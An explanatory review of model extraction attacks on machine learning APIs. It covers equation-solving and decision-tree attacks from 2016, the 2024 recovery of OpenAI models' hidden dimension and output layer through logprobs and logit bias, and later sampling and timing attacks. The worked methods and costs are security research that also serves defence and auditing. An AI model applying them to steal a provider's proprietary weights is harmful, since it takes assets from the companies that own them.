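# What can be extracted from machine learning models through their APIs

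## What an API reveals, and the first extraction attacks in 2016

Companies often sell access to a machine learning model while keeping the model on their own servers. Customers send inputs and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API). The company keeps secret the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) count these weights among a provider's most valuable assets in *From Models to Services*, a review of the security of such services.

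Every output of a model depends on its weights, so every output carries some information about them. Researchers call attempts to learn about the weights from inputs and outputs alone "model extraction" or "model stealing". How much an attacker can learn depends on the kind of model and on how much the API returns. Some APIs return only text or the name of a category. Others also return the probabilities behind the answer, and most extraction attacks rely on them.

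### How a language model produces its outputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can serve as an example because the company released its weights, which makes its dimensions public. The model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It first replaces each input token with a vector of 2,880 numbers. The length of this vector, called the hidden dimension, stays the same throughout the model.

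The vectors then pass through 36 layers, each made up of attention and a feed-forward block. Attention combines information across positions, so that the vector for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Feed-forward blocks hold 114.71 billion of the model's 116.83 billion weights, while attention holds 0.96 billion. This is partly because each feed-forward block contains 128 alternative sub-networks, of which the model uses four for each token.

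After the last layer, the vector at the final position, h, holds everything the model will use to choose the next token. One more matrix, the output projection matrix W, turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W·h

The entries of z are the logits. In gpt-oss-120b, W has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, or about 579 million weights, which is half a percent of the model.

A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

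pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logarithms of these probabilities, the logprobs, would be −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the logprobs are the same as the gaps between the logits, but the overall level is lost, because logits of 12, 11 and 10 would produce exactly the same probabilities. In exact arithmetic the level stays hidden, but Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding in computer arithmetic can reveal it.

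The service usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A customer who receives only text learns which token was drawn, while one who also receives logprobs gets a precise measurement of the model's final computation.

Some APIs have also let customers change the logits. OpenAI's API reference describes a setting called logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the service adds to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. OpenAI's help page *Using logit bias to define token probability* uses the prompt "Once upon a", which the model will probably continue with " time". A bias of −100 on that token bans it, but "time" without the leading space is a different token and needs its own ban. Smaller biases make a token more or less likely. In the three-token example, a bias of 1 on the least likely token raises its probability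 from 0.090 to 0.212.

The logit bias setting is meant to let developers steer a model's wording, but a customer can also use it to take measurements, by adding a known amount to one logit and observing how the probabilities change. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used it this way. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have since withdrawn logit bias and now return only the logprob of the token produced.

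### What an attacker may be after

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, and an attack can succeed in one sense and fail in another. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) sorted earlier attacks by their goals.

An attacker may only want a model that does the same job equally well. The attacker then uses the target as a cheap source of labelled examples, and the copy doesn't need to repeat the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call this goal "task accuracy".

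Matching the target's outputs, including its mistakes, is a harder goal. This is called fidelity when the attacker cares about a particular range of inputs, such as ordinary photographs, and functional equivalence when the copy must agree with the target on every possible input. Someone who wants to find emails that slip past a spam filter needs fidelity, because a copy more accurate than the filter would catch some of the emails that the filter misses.

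The most ambitious goal is to recover the weights themselves. Jagielski and colleagues point out that for many neural networks it is impossible to obtain an identical copy from outputs alone. In a ReLU network, for example, units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Doubling all the weights (and the bias) leading into one unit and halving the weights leading out leaves every output the same. So does swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections. No query can detect these changes, which are called symmetries. "Parameter recovery" therefore means working out the weights exactly or up to such symmetries.

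Parameter recovery differs from imitation, also called distillation, in which the attacker trains a second model on the first one's answers. The second model can achieve high accuracy and often good fidelity to the first, but its weights need not resemble the originals.

### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Research on extraction goes back at least to 2005, when Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed how to recover a simple classifier from its yes-or-no answers. Most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards. That year, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues turned to commercial cloud services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*.

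Unlike today's chatbots, these services trained a fairly small model on a table of data that the customer uploaded, and the customer could then send new rows for prediction. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other users for each query, and Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Anyone who could copy a model could stop paying for it, which gave attackers a financial motive. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned a confidence value along with the predicted category, often to many decimal places.

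For logistic regression, a confidence value is enough to write down an equation. This model takes d numerical features x, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias (b), and squeezes the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The formula is easy to invert, because the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), equals w·x + b. The attacker chose x and received p, so each query gives a linear equation in which only the d weights and the bias are unknown. With d + 1 queries, the attacker can solve for all d + 1 unknowns, provided that no equation can be derived from the others.

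Two features are enough to see it work. Suppose the API returns these probabilities:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ + b = −1 |

So b = 0, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can now compute the model's answer to any input without paying for it. For (3, 1), the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 0.881.

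Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regression models trained on a range of public data sets. It needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to extract than one trained on a hundred. This is a problem for a service that hopes to recoup the cost of training through fees per prediction.

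### Decision trees and the tests on Amazon and BigML

Decision trees require a different attack because they have no smooth formula to invert. A tree sorts an input through a series of questions ("Is the size above 40?") until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, with a fixed category and confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the confidence value often differs from leaf to leaf, so it can be used to identify the leaf. Their path-finding attack starts with an arbitrary input, say size 50 and colour red, and records the confidence value. It then varies one feature at a time. If sizes 0 and 100 both return a different value from size 50, the tree must split on size between 0 and 50 and again between 50 and 100. Repeatedly halving each interval locates the thresholds, here 40 and 60. Trying each colour reveals the splits on colour. Each new confidence value indicates a new leaf, which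 the attack explores in the same way until none remain. BigML also accepted inputs with features left blank, for which the tree stopped partway down. This let the attackers map the tree layer by layer from the top, which cut the number of queries for one tree with 318 leaves from 101,057 to 29,609.

The researchers tested both methods on the live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as the targets. In every case below, the copy matched the target on 100% of the inputs tested.

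| Service and model | Data set | Queries | Time (seconds) | Amazon's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Circles (synthetic) | 278 | 28 | $0.03 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Iris flowers | 644 | 68 | $0.07 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult (income) | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |
| BigML, decision tree | German credit | 1,150 | 631 | – |
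| BigML, decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 | – |

Waiting for the services to reply took most of the time. On BigML, the price would depend on the fee the model's owner had set.

The Amazon figures are higher than d + 1 partly because Amazon transformed the data before passing it to the model. By default, the service sorted each numerical feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight, a process its documentation only partly described. The researchers found the edges of the bins by looking for points where the output jumped. Amazon also treated a blank feature as zero, so they could isolate one unknown at a time by sending inputs with only one feature filled in.

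Equation solving partly succeeded on small neural networks. The main test case had one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 weights. Its equations are not linear, so the researchers used gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to look for weights that reproduced the answers they had collected. With one query per weight, the copy agreed with the target on 98.68% of test data. Agreement rose to 99.89% with two queries per weight and 99.96% with five. Complete agreement on the tested inputs took an average of 54,100 queries across several networks of this kind, or about 50 per weight. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) puts the number of queries needed for equation solving at 1 to 4 per parameter, depending on the type of model.

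Researchers disagree about whether this counts as parameter recovery. Oliynyk and colleagues list it as an attack that extracts exact parameters, while Jagielski and colleagues class it as learning, meaning imitation. The second reading seems better, because Tramèr and colleagues warn that the search may settle on a network that does not exactly match the target's behaviour, and they measured agreement between outputs, not weights.

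### Returning only the label

Since the attacks use confidence values, the obvious defence is to withhold them and return only the predicted category. Tramèr and colleagues tested this and a milder defence, rounding the values. Rounding did little to protect multiclass logistic regression. Rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack, and rounding to two or three weakened it but still left it far more effective than an attack using labels alone. Rounding protected several of the decision trees better, because it gave different leaves the same identifying value.

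When the API returned only labels, the researchers resorted to retraining. They queried the target, trained a local model on its answers, and chose new queries close to the local model's decision boundary, the line where it switches from one category to another. The local model is least certain about these inputs, so labels there improve it most. For two-category logistic regression, 827 queries on average produced a copy that agreed with the target on more than 99% of inputs. Models with several categories took 26,000 queries on average to pass 99.9% agreement, roughly 100 times as many as equation solving needed.

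Withholding confidence values worked best as a defence for neural networks. Without those values, an average of 108,200 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.16% of test data. With them, 5,410 queries had been enough for more than 99.9% agreement. Choosing the queries carefully hardly helped. At Google's minimum price, 108,200 queries would have cost about $54, and the researchers doubted that an attacker would save money compared with paying for predictions as an honest customer. The defence made extraction more expensive but did not prevent it, and it would also deny confidence values to honest customers who needed them.

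### Why the method did not carry over to deep networks

Logistic regression is easy to extract because a single transformation turns each answer into a linear equation in the model's weights. This doesn't work for a network with hidden layers, because its outputs depend on weights from different layers multiplied together and passed through non-linear units. An attacker can search for the weights by gradient descent, but may find quite different weights that also fit the answers.

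Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely retraining can reproduce a network under generous conditions. They gave the attacker the target's training images (pictures of clothing) and training settings. They also fixed the random starting weights and the order of the images, so that only tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic remained. The copies still agreed with the target on just 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of inputs made of random noise. These differences hardly matter to an attacker who wants a useful classifier, since the models were only about 90% accurate, but they show that retraining fell far short of recovering the original function, let alone its weights.

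They also proved that no method can be efficient on every network. Some two-layer networks output zero almost everywhere, and an attacker has to find by chance the small region where they do not. With 8-bit image pixels as inputs, such a network with nine hidden units can require on the order of 17 million queries. Networks trained on real data need not behave this way, so the proof does not rule out efficient attacks on them.

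Gpt-oss-120b is also much larger, with more than 50 million times as many weights as the network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. One query per weight at Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 would cost about $11.7 million. A wealthy attacker could pay that, but would then face a system of equations far harder to solve than those of 2016. Later researchers looked instead for cases where the equations are still manageable. They studied small ReLU networks, which are linear within each region of their input space, and the last step of a language model, z = W·h, which is linear throughout.

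## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's production models

In March 2024, two teams independently showed that the equation z = W·h is enough to recover part of a commercial language model. Carlini and colleagues extracted the output projection matrix W of two OpenAI models, up to an unknown change of coordinates, and the hidden dimension of three more. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used nearly the same method to estimate the hidden dimension of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Carlini and colleagues had come across the idea in 2020, but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on the APIs of models like ChatGPT.

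### How logits reveal the hidden dimension

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 logits for each prompt, all from a hidden vector h that may contain only 4,096 numbers. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the columns of the last layer's matrix W, with the entries of h as the weights. If d is the hidden dimension, W has d columns, so all the logit vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

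Take a model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two:

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that the third set equals the second minus the first. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two sets. There are only two independent directions, so the hidden dimension is two.

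The attacker collects logit vectors for thousands of prompts and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds the independent directions in a set of vectors and gives each direction a size, called its singular value. The three logit vectors above have singular values of 8.95, 3.99 and 0. Rounding errors in a real model turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the singular values. The drop appears only after the attacker has collected more than d vectors.

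Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models, and five of the estimates were within one of the true hidden dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768 but appeared to have 757. At the model's usual numerical precision, its hidden vectors actually vary in only 757 directions. The other 11 showed up at higher precision, with very small singular values.

### Rebuilding the logits from five logprobs

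OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens rather than logits, and it let customers add a logit bias to as many as 300 tokens. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the logits.

Let R be the most likely token and i any other token. Adding a large bias B to token i lifts it into the top five, so the API returns a logprob y for both:

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − N

y_R = z_R − N

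N is the logarithm of the total in the softmax formula. The bias changes N, but N is the same for both tokens and cancels when the attacker subtracts one equation from the other:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

In the example, the most likely token for prompt 1 is C. With a bias of 10 on D, the API would return −0.001 for D and −7.001 for C. The formula gives −0.001 + 7.001 − 10 = −3, which is the true difference between D's logit of 0 and C's logit of 3.

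One query can lift four tokens into the top five alongside the reference token R, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. These queries reveal the differences between logits but not their overall level. The attacker can still subtract each logit vector's average from it and analyse the result.

Both teams found ways to save queries. An attacker who wants only the hidden dimension can measure slightly more than d tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues also used logit bias to make the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthened the prompt, so a single query returned logprobs for many different prompts. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that once the attacker has d full logit vectors, d logits are enough to work out the rest of any new one, just as C always equals A + B and D always equals 2A − B in the example. For a model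 like gpt-3.5-turbo, this would reduce the number of queries needed for each further prompt to about 800.

The API also gave Finlayson and colleagues slightly different answers to the same query, possibly because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between their log-probabilities to tell which version had produced each answer. With four versions, a full set of logits would take about 133,000 queries.

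### What remains unknown about the matrix

The same decomposition that reveals the hidden dimension also yields W, but in unknown coordinates. If the logit vectors are the columns of a matrix Q and the hidden vectors are the columns of a matrix H, then Q = W·H. SVD splits Q into three factors, U·Σ·Vᵀ. After dropping the negligible singular values, the attacker has

U·Σ = W·G

where G is an unknown d × d matrix. The columns of U·Σ and the columns of W span the same space, but the attacker never saw H and so can't tell which set of columns the model really uses. In the example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged. More generally, (W·S)·(S⁻¹·h) = W·h for any invertible matrix S.

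Part of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because no attack on a standard transformer can recover W exactly from its outputs. Carlini and colleagues proved this by constructing a second model with a different W that answers every query identically. The second model rotates the vectors that each layer produces and reverses the rotation at the next layer's input. Transformers normalise the length of these vectors, so most changes of coordinates would alter the model's outputs, but rotations and reflections preserve length and do not. SVD therefore leaves more unknown than necessary, since most of the other possibilities for G could in principle be ruled out.

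For example, in Meta's open model LLaMA 7B, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million. G has about 16.8 million, and a rotation of the same size has about 8.4 million degrees of freedom.

Carlini and colleagues suggest one possible way around the symmetry. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which allows few distinct values. Perhaps only one of the matrices that fit the outputs consists entirely of permitted values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case, though particular cases may be easier.

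### The results for five OpenAI models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five models that were available on 1 January 2024, and it confirmed that the hidden dimensions they recovered for all five were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Output projection matrix | Cost of extracting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered up to G | $4 |
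| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered up to G | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not extracted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not extracted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not extracted | $8,000 (estimate) |

To protect the weights, the researchers did not recover the last three matrices, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the dimensions of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. To check the ada and babbage matrices, the researchers calculated the G that best aligned each one with the true weights. The remaining error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialised weights in their tests on open models. An outside attacker could not do this alignment, because it requires the true weights.

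Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, reasoning that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs can only make the dimension look larger. For instance, if 504 of the outputs were corrupted, a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600.

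The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 much better than it supports 4,096. The researchers did not identify any corrupted outputs. Many models also have hidden dimensions that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 (1,536) and gpt-oss-120b (2,880). Carlini and colleagues knew the true figures for two related models but could not publish them.

Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used around 7 billion parameters per token, since most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. This estimate is even less certain because it depends on the earlier guess about the hidden dimension. They acknowledged that the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its sub-networks for each token, as gpt-oss-120b does.

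### How much of the model this is

In LLaMA 7B, the 131 million entries of W make up just under 2% of the model's roughly 7 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, beyond what its width suggests about the size of the model. They considered the result important because no one had extracted precise information about a deployed transformer before. Their method cannot recover the layer below, because it relies on a purely linear step and the earlier layers are not linear.

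Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar pattern beyond the last layer. Logits for many combinations of prompts and responses also form matrices of approximately low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. This method predicts the model's output, so it is closer to imitation than to parameter recovery.

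### Narrowing down the last layer with an ellipse

An attacker can use normalisation to narrow the unknown matrix G down to an unknown rotation or reflection. Nearly all current language models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before multiplying it by W, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches and rotates the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. With enough outputs, an attacker can work out the ellipse's shape and learn how W stretches space, which leaves only the rotation or reflection unknown.

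Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) developed a more reliable fitting method and tested it on a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. The estimates closely matched the true values, but those for the amount of stretching were consistently slightly too low.

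So the method does recover more of the last layer, but the cost rises steeply with the hidden dimension. An ellipse in a plane has five unknowns, and one in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2. The attacker needs about one set of outputs per unknown, and each set takes more queries as d grows. The 2025 paper gives these estimates, based on OpenAI's prices in September of that year:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Sets of outputs needed | Cost of queries |
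|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. It grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling the dimension makes fitting take 64 times as long. The largest ellipse that Finlayson and colleagues timed had 256 dimensions. Babbage-002 has six times as many, and fitting an ellipse that size would take about 47,000 times as long. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, they extrapolated to thousands of years on 64 processors, but warned that this was only a rough indication.

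### A vulnerability or a tool for auditing

Carlini and colleagues treated the discovery as a security flaw. They notified the affected companies in December 2023, gave them 90 days to respond, and argued that companies should design APIs with security in mind. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to see it as a feature. They argued that knowing the hidden dimension does not help a competitor build a better model, and that customers can use it to check what they are paying for.

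The check works because each model's logits occupy their own subspace, which identifies the model. In a test on Pythia-70M, an output from one training checkpoint fitted only that checkpoint's subspace, and not even those of the checkpoints immediately before and after it. A change in the subspace means that W has changed. If the logits for a prompt change but the subspace does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or updated only the earlier layers. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

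Anyone who has extracted a model's subspace can make up new outputs that lie inside it. Forging outputs that lie on the ellipse is much harder, because the forger would first have to fit the ellipse. In the 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues propose that a provider share its ellipse with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the output's logprobs lay on the ellipse.

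Customers can monitor a model for changes without extracting its last layer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and compared the average logprobs of the next token over time. On open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method doesn't reveal what kind of change occurred, but it doesn't need logit bias, so a provider could block the extraction attack and still let customers detect changes, as long as it kept returning logprobs.

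### What Google and OpenAI changed

Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to Carlini and colleagues, both companies limited the use of logit bias and logprobs together. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

Customers noticed OpenAI's change before they knew the reason for it. On the company's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* reported that logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer altered the logprobs. The user had relied on the old behaviour to see logprobs for particular tokens. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user said that the API now returned the top 20 logprobs instead of five.

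The attack is still possible after the change, but it takes more queries. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until it overtakes the most likely one, and the bias required equals the gap between their logits. In the example, D overtakes C once D's bias exceeds 3. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, up from 0.25, and was somewhat less precise. Chen and Gong have since used token choices alone to recover the whole 512 × 64 output layer of a small model, up to an invertible matrix.

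Removing logit bias would stop both kinds of attack, but developers use it to ban words, keep answers to a required format and imitate fine-tuning. OpenAI still offers it on some models. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve only some of these uses. They also consider limiting the number of queries per prompt that use logit bias. Because an attacker could open several accounts, the provider would have to count these queries across all customers, which would create privacy risks.

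Providers could also disguise the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small's hidden dimension look like 1,024 by adding extra columns to its output matrix and feeding them random noise. Storing weights at lower precision does not hide the dimension, since the attack worked equally well on LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that an attacker can repeat each query to average out fresh noise in the logits, and that using the same noise for every prompt leaves the hidden dimension visible. They instead generated the noise from the hidden vector with a secret key, so that it stayed the same when a prompt was repeated but changed between prompts. On Mistral-7B, adding this noise to a quarter of the tokens defeated the attacks they tried, but it lowered the model's score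 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 57.8% to 55.3%.

A second version first applied a curve that preserves the ranking of the logits, and scored 56.6%. It also shifted about half of the total probability to different tokens. The shift barely affected the quality test scores, because they depended mainly on the model's top choices, but customers who use logprobs would receive very different values from the model's original ones.

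## What the restricted APIs of 2026 still reveal

The 2024 attacks relied on logprobs and logit bias. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models returned no logprobs, although some cheaper and older models still did. Researchers have therefore looked for information in what the APIs still expose, including repeated samples, response times and the text itself.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

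OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, still lists logit bias and up to 20 logprobs per position, but support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request logprobs or change the temperature, which controls how random the output is, on newer models only if they switch off reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. They can do this on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return no logprobs. The guide has no rule on logit bias and does not cover GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November.

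Even with reasoning off, the number of logprobs returned can vary between models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested four GPT-5 models, and all of them returned the logprob of the token produced. GPT-5.1 also returned the top five, but the other three gave a server error when the user asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, so the errors may have been a fault rather than a policy.

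Anthropic lets customers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores any request for logprobs or logit bias, and the logprobs field in the reply is always empty.

Google used to promote logprobs in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, which shows developers how to print them for the chosen token and its main alternatives. In 2026, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs but the two newer models did not. Someone replied that this was intended for all 3.X models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user said that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. These forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and they do not cover Gemini 4.

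This variety helps explain why researchers disagree about what an attacker can see. Ellis and colleagues assume one logprob per generated token and no logit bias. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026), a study of how easily models recite their training data, assumes up to 20 logprobs. It lists 20 for GPT-4 and Gemini, five for Microsoft's Azure service, and none for GPT-5 or Claude. Each assumption fits some models, but both allow the attacker more than GPT-6 Astra and Claude do.

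### Repeated sampling in place of logit bias

The first stage of NightVision, an attack by Ellis and colleagues, estimates the hidden dimension with the same rank argument as the 2024 attacks. The argument requires a complete grid of logprobs, with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. Logit bias let an attacker fill in any cell. Without it, the attacker sees a token's logprob only when the model outputs that token, and different prompts usually lead to different tokens.

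NightVision gets around this by sending each prompt up to a million times and recording every token that comes back. Some tokens never appear for some prompts, which leaves gaps in the grid of prompts (rows) and tokens (columns). The attacker deletes the row or column with the largest share of gaps and repeats this until none remain. The remaining entries are logprobs rather than logits, but each row differs from the logits only by a constant, which adds at most one to the rank.

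Ordinary prompts don't work well because the model gives most of the probability to a few tokens. The researchers instead used strings of five characters drawn at random from scripts and symbol sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, combinations that were probably absent from the model's training data. They then changed the best strings one character at a time to make the model's prediction even less certain.

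They also set the temperature to 2, which halves every logit before the softmax. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, this changes the probabilities from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. For one of the random strings, the higher temperature reduced the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68% to 14%.

The attack still needs a huge number of samples. Suppose that all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The chance that a particular token appears at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴺ. It has to appear for all D prompts, so the expected number of shared tokens is

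V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴺ)ᴰ

The number of shared tokens in the grid must be at least the hidden dimension. With 20,000 prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens, reaching 4,096 shared tokens takes about 870,000 samples per prompt. Real probabilities are less even, which raises the number of samples needed, but deleting the most difficult prompts lowers it.

In the 2024 attacks, the singular values dropped sharply at the hidden dimension, but the equivalent values in NightVision's smaller grid decline gradually. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that estimates the dimension from the bend in the curve and rounds it up to a multiple of 128. They tuned it on seven models and left it unchanged for the 32 test models. The rounding suits most models, but it would prevent an exact answer for gpt-oss-120b, whose hidden dimension of 2,880 is not a multiple of 128.

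### Depth and parameter count from response times

The second stage uses the time a model takes to respond to a long input. Before it can produce its first token, the model has to process the whole input. In each layer, attention compares every token with the others, so this work grows with the square of the input's length. The rest of the layer's work grows only in proportion to the length. By the researchers' formula, attention becomes the larger part in Llama 3.1 8B at around 16,000 tokens. Beyond that point, the response time T is roughly

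T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the input and d is the hidden dimension. The constant β depends on the hardware and software, and α covers fixed delays. The attacker estimates both by timing open models whose dimensions are public. The attacker then sends the target inputs of different lengths, asks for a single token each time, and solves for L.

For example, suppose a 32-layer model and the target model have the same hidden dimension and run on the same hardware. If the target's response time rises 1.5 times as steeply with ℓ², it has about 48 layers.

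Timing reveals only the product of depth L and hidden dimension d, so an error in the first stage's estimate of d carries over into the second stage's estimate of L. If the estimate of d is half the true value, the estimate of L will be twice the true value.

To get from these dimensions to a parameter count, Ellis and colleagues assume that the target resembles Meta's Llama models. With their default proportions, and leaving out a negligible term, the formula is

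P ≈ 2 · V · d + 13 · L · d²

The first term covers the input and output matrices, and the second covers the layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the formula correctly gives 8.03 billion parameters. For gpt-oss-120b it gives about 5 billion, less than a twentieth of the true figure, even with the correct depth and hidden dimension, because the default formula doesn't account for the 128 alternative sub-networks in each layer. In their tests, the researchers used each model's real proportions where they had them, which an attacker couldn't do if the design were undisclosed.

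### How accurate NightVision is and what it costs

The 32 test models had between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The average error on the hidden dimension was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. The average error was lowest, at 9%, for mixture-of-experts models, the type gpt-oss-120b belongs to. For Llama 3.1 8B, even a million samples per prompt were not enough, and the rule's search range for the bend was 1,655 to 3,077, well below the true value of 4,096.

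Errors on the other two quantities were larger. These averages are for models with more than about 3 billion parameters:

| Quantity | Average error, hidden dimension known | Average error, hidden dimension estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | – | about 40% |
| Depth | about 53% | about 25% |
| Parameter count | about 53% | about 65% |

Depth estimates seem oddly more accurate when the hidden dimension is itself only an estimate, but the two columns may cover somewhat different groups of models, so they are not directly comparable. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 65% error would mean an estimate of about 3 billion or 13 billion. That is accurate enough to distinguish the model from one with 80 billion parameters, but not from one with 12 billion.

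For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors on depth and parameter count often exceeded 100%, because attention took up too little of the response time. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models needed a separate formula, since many of their layers use a form of attention whose computation does not grow with the square of the sequence length.

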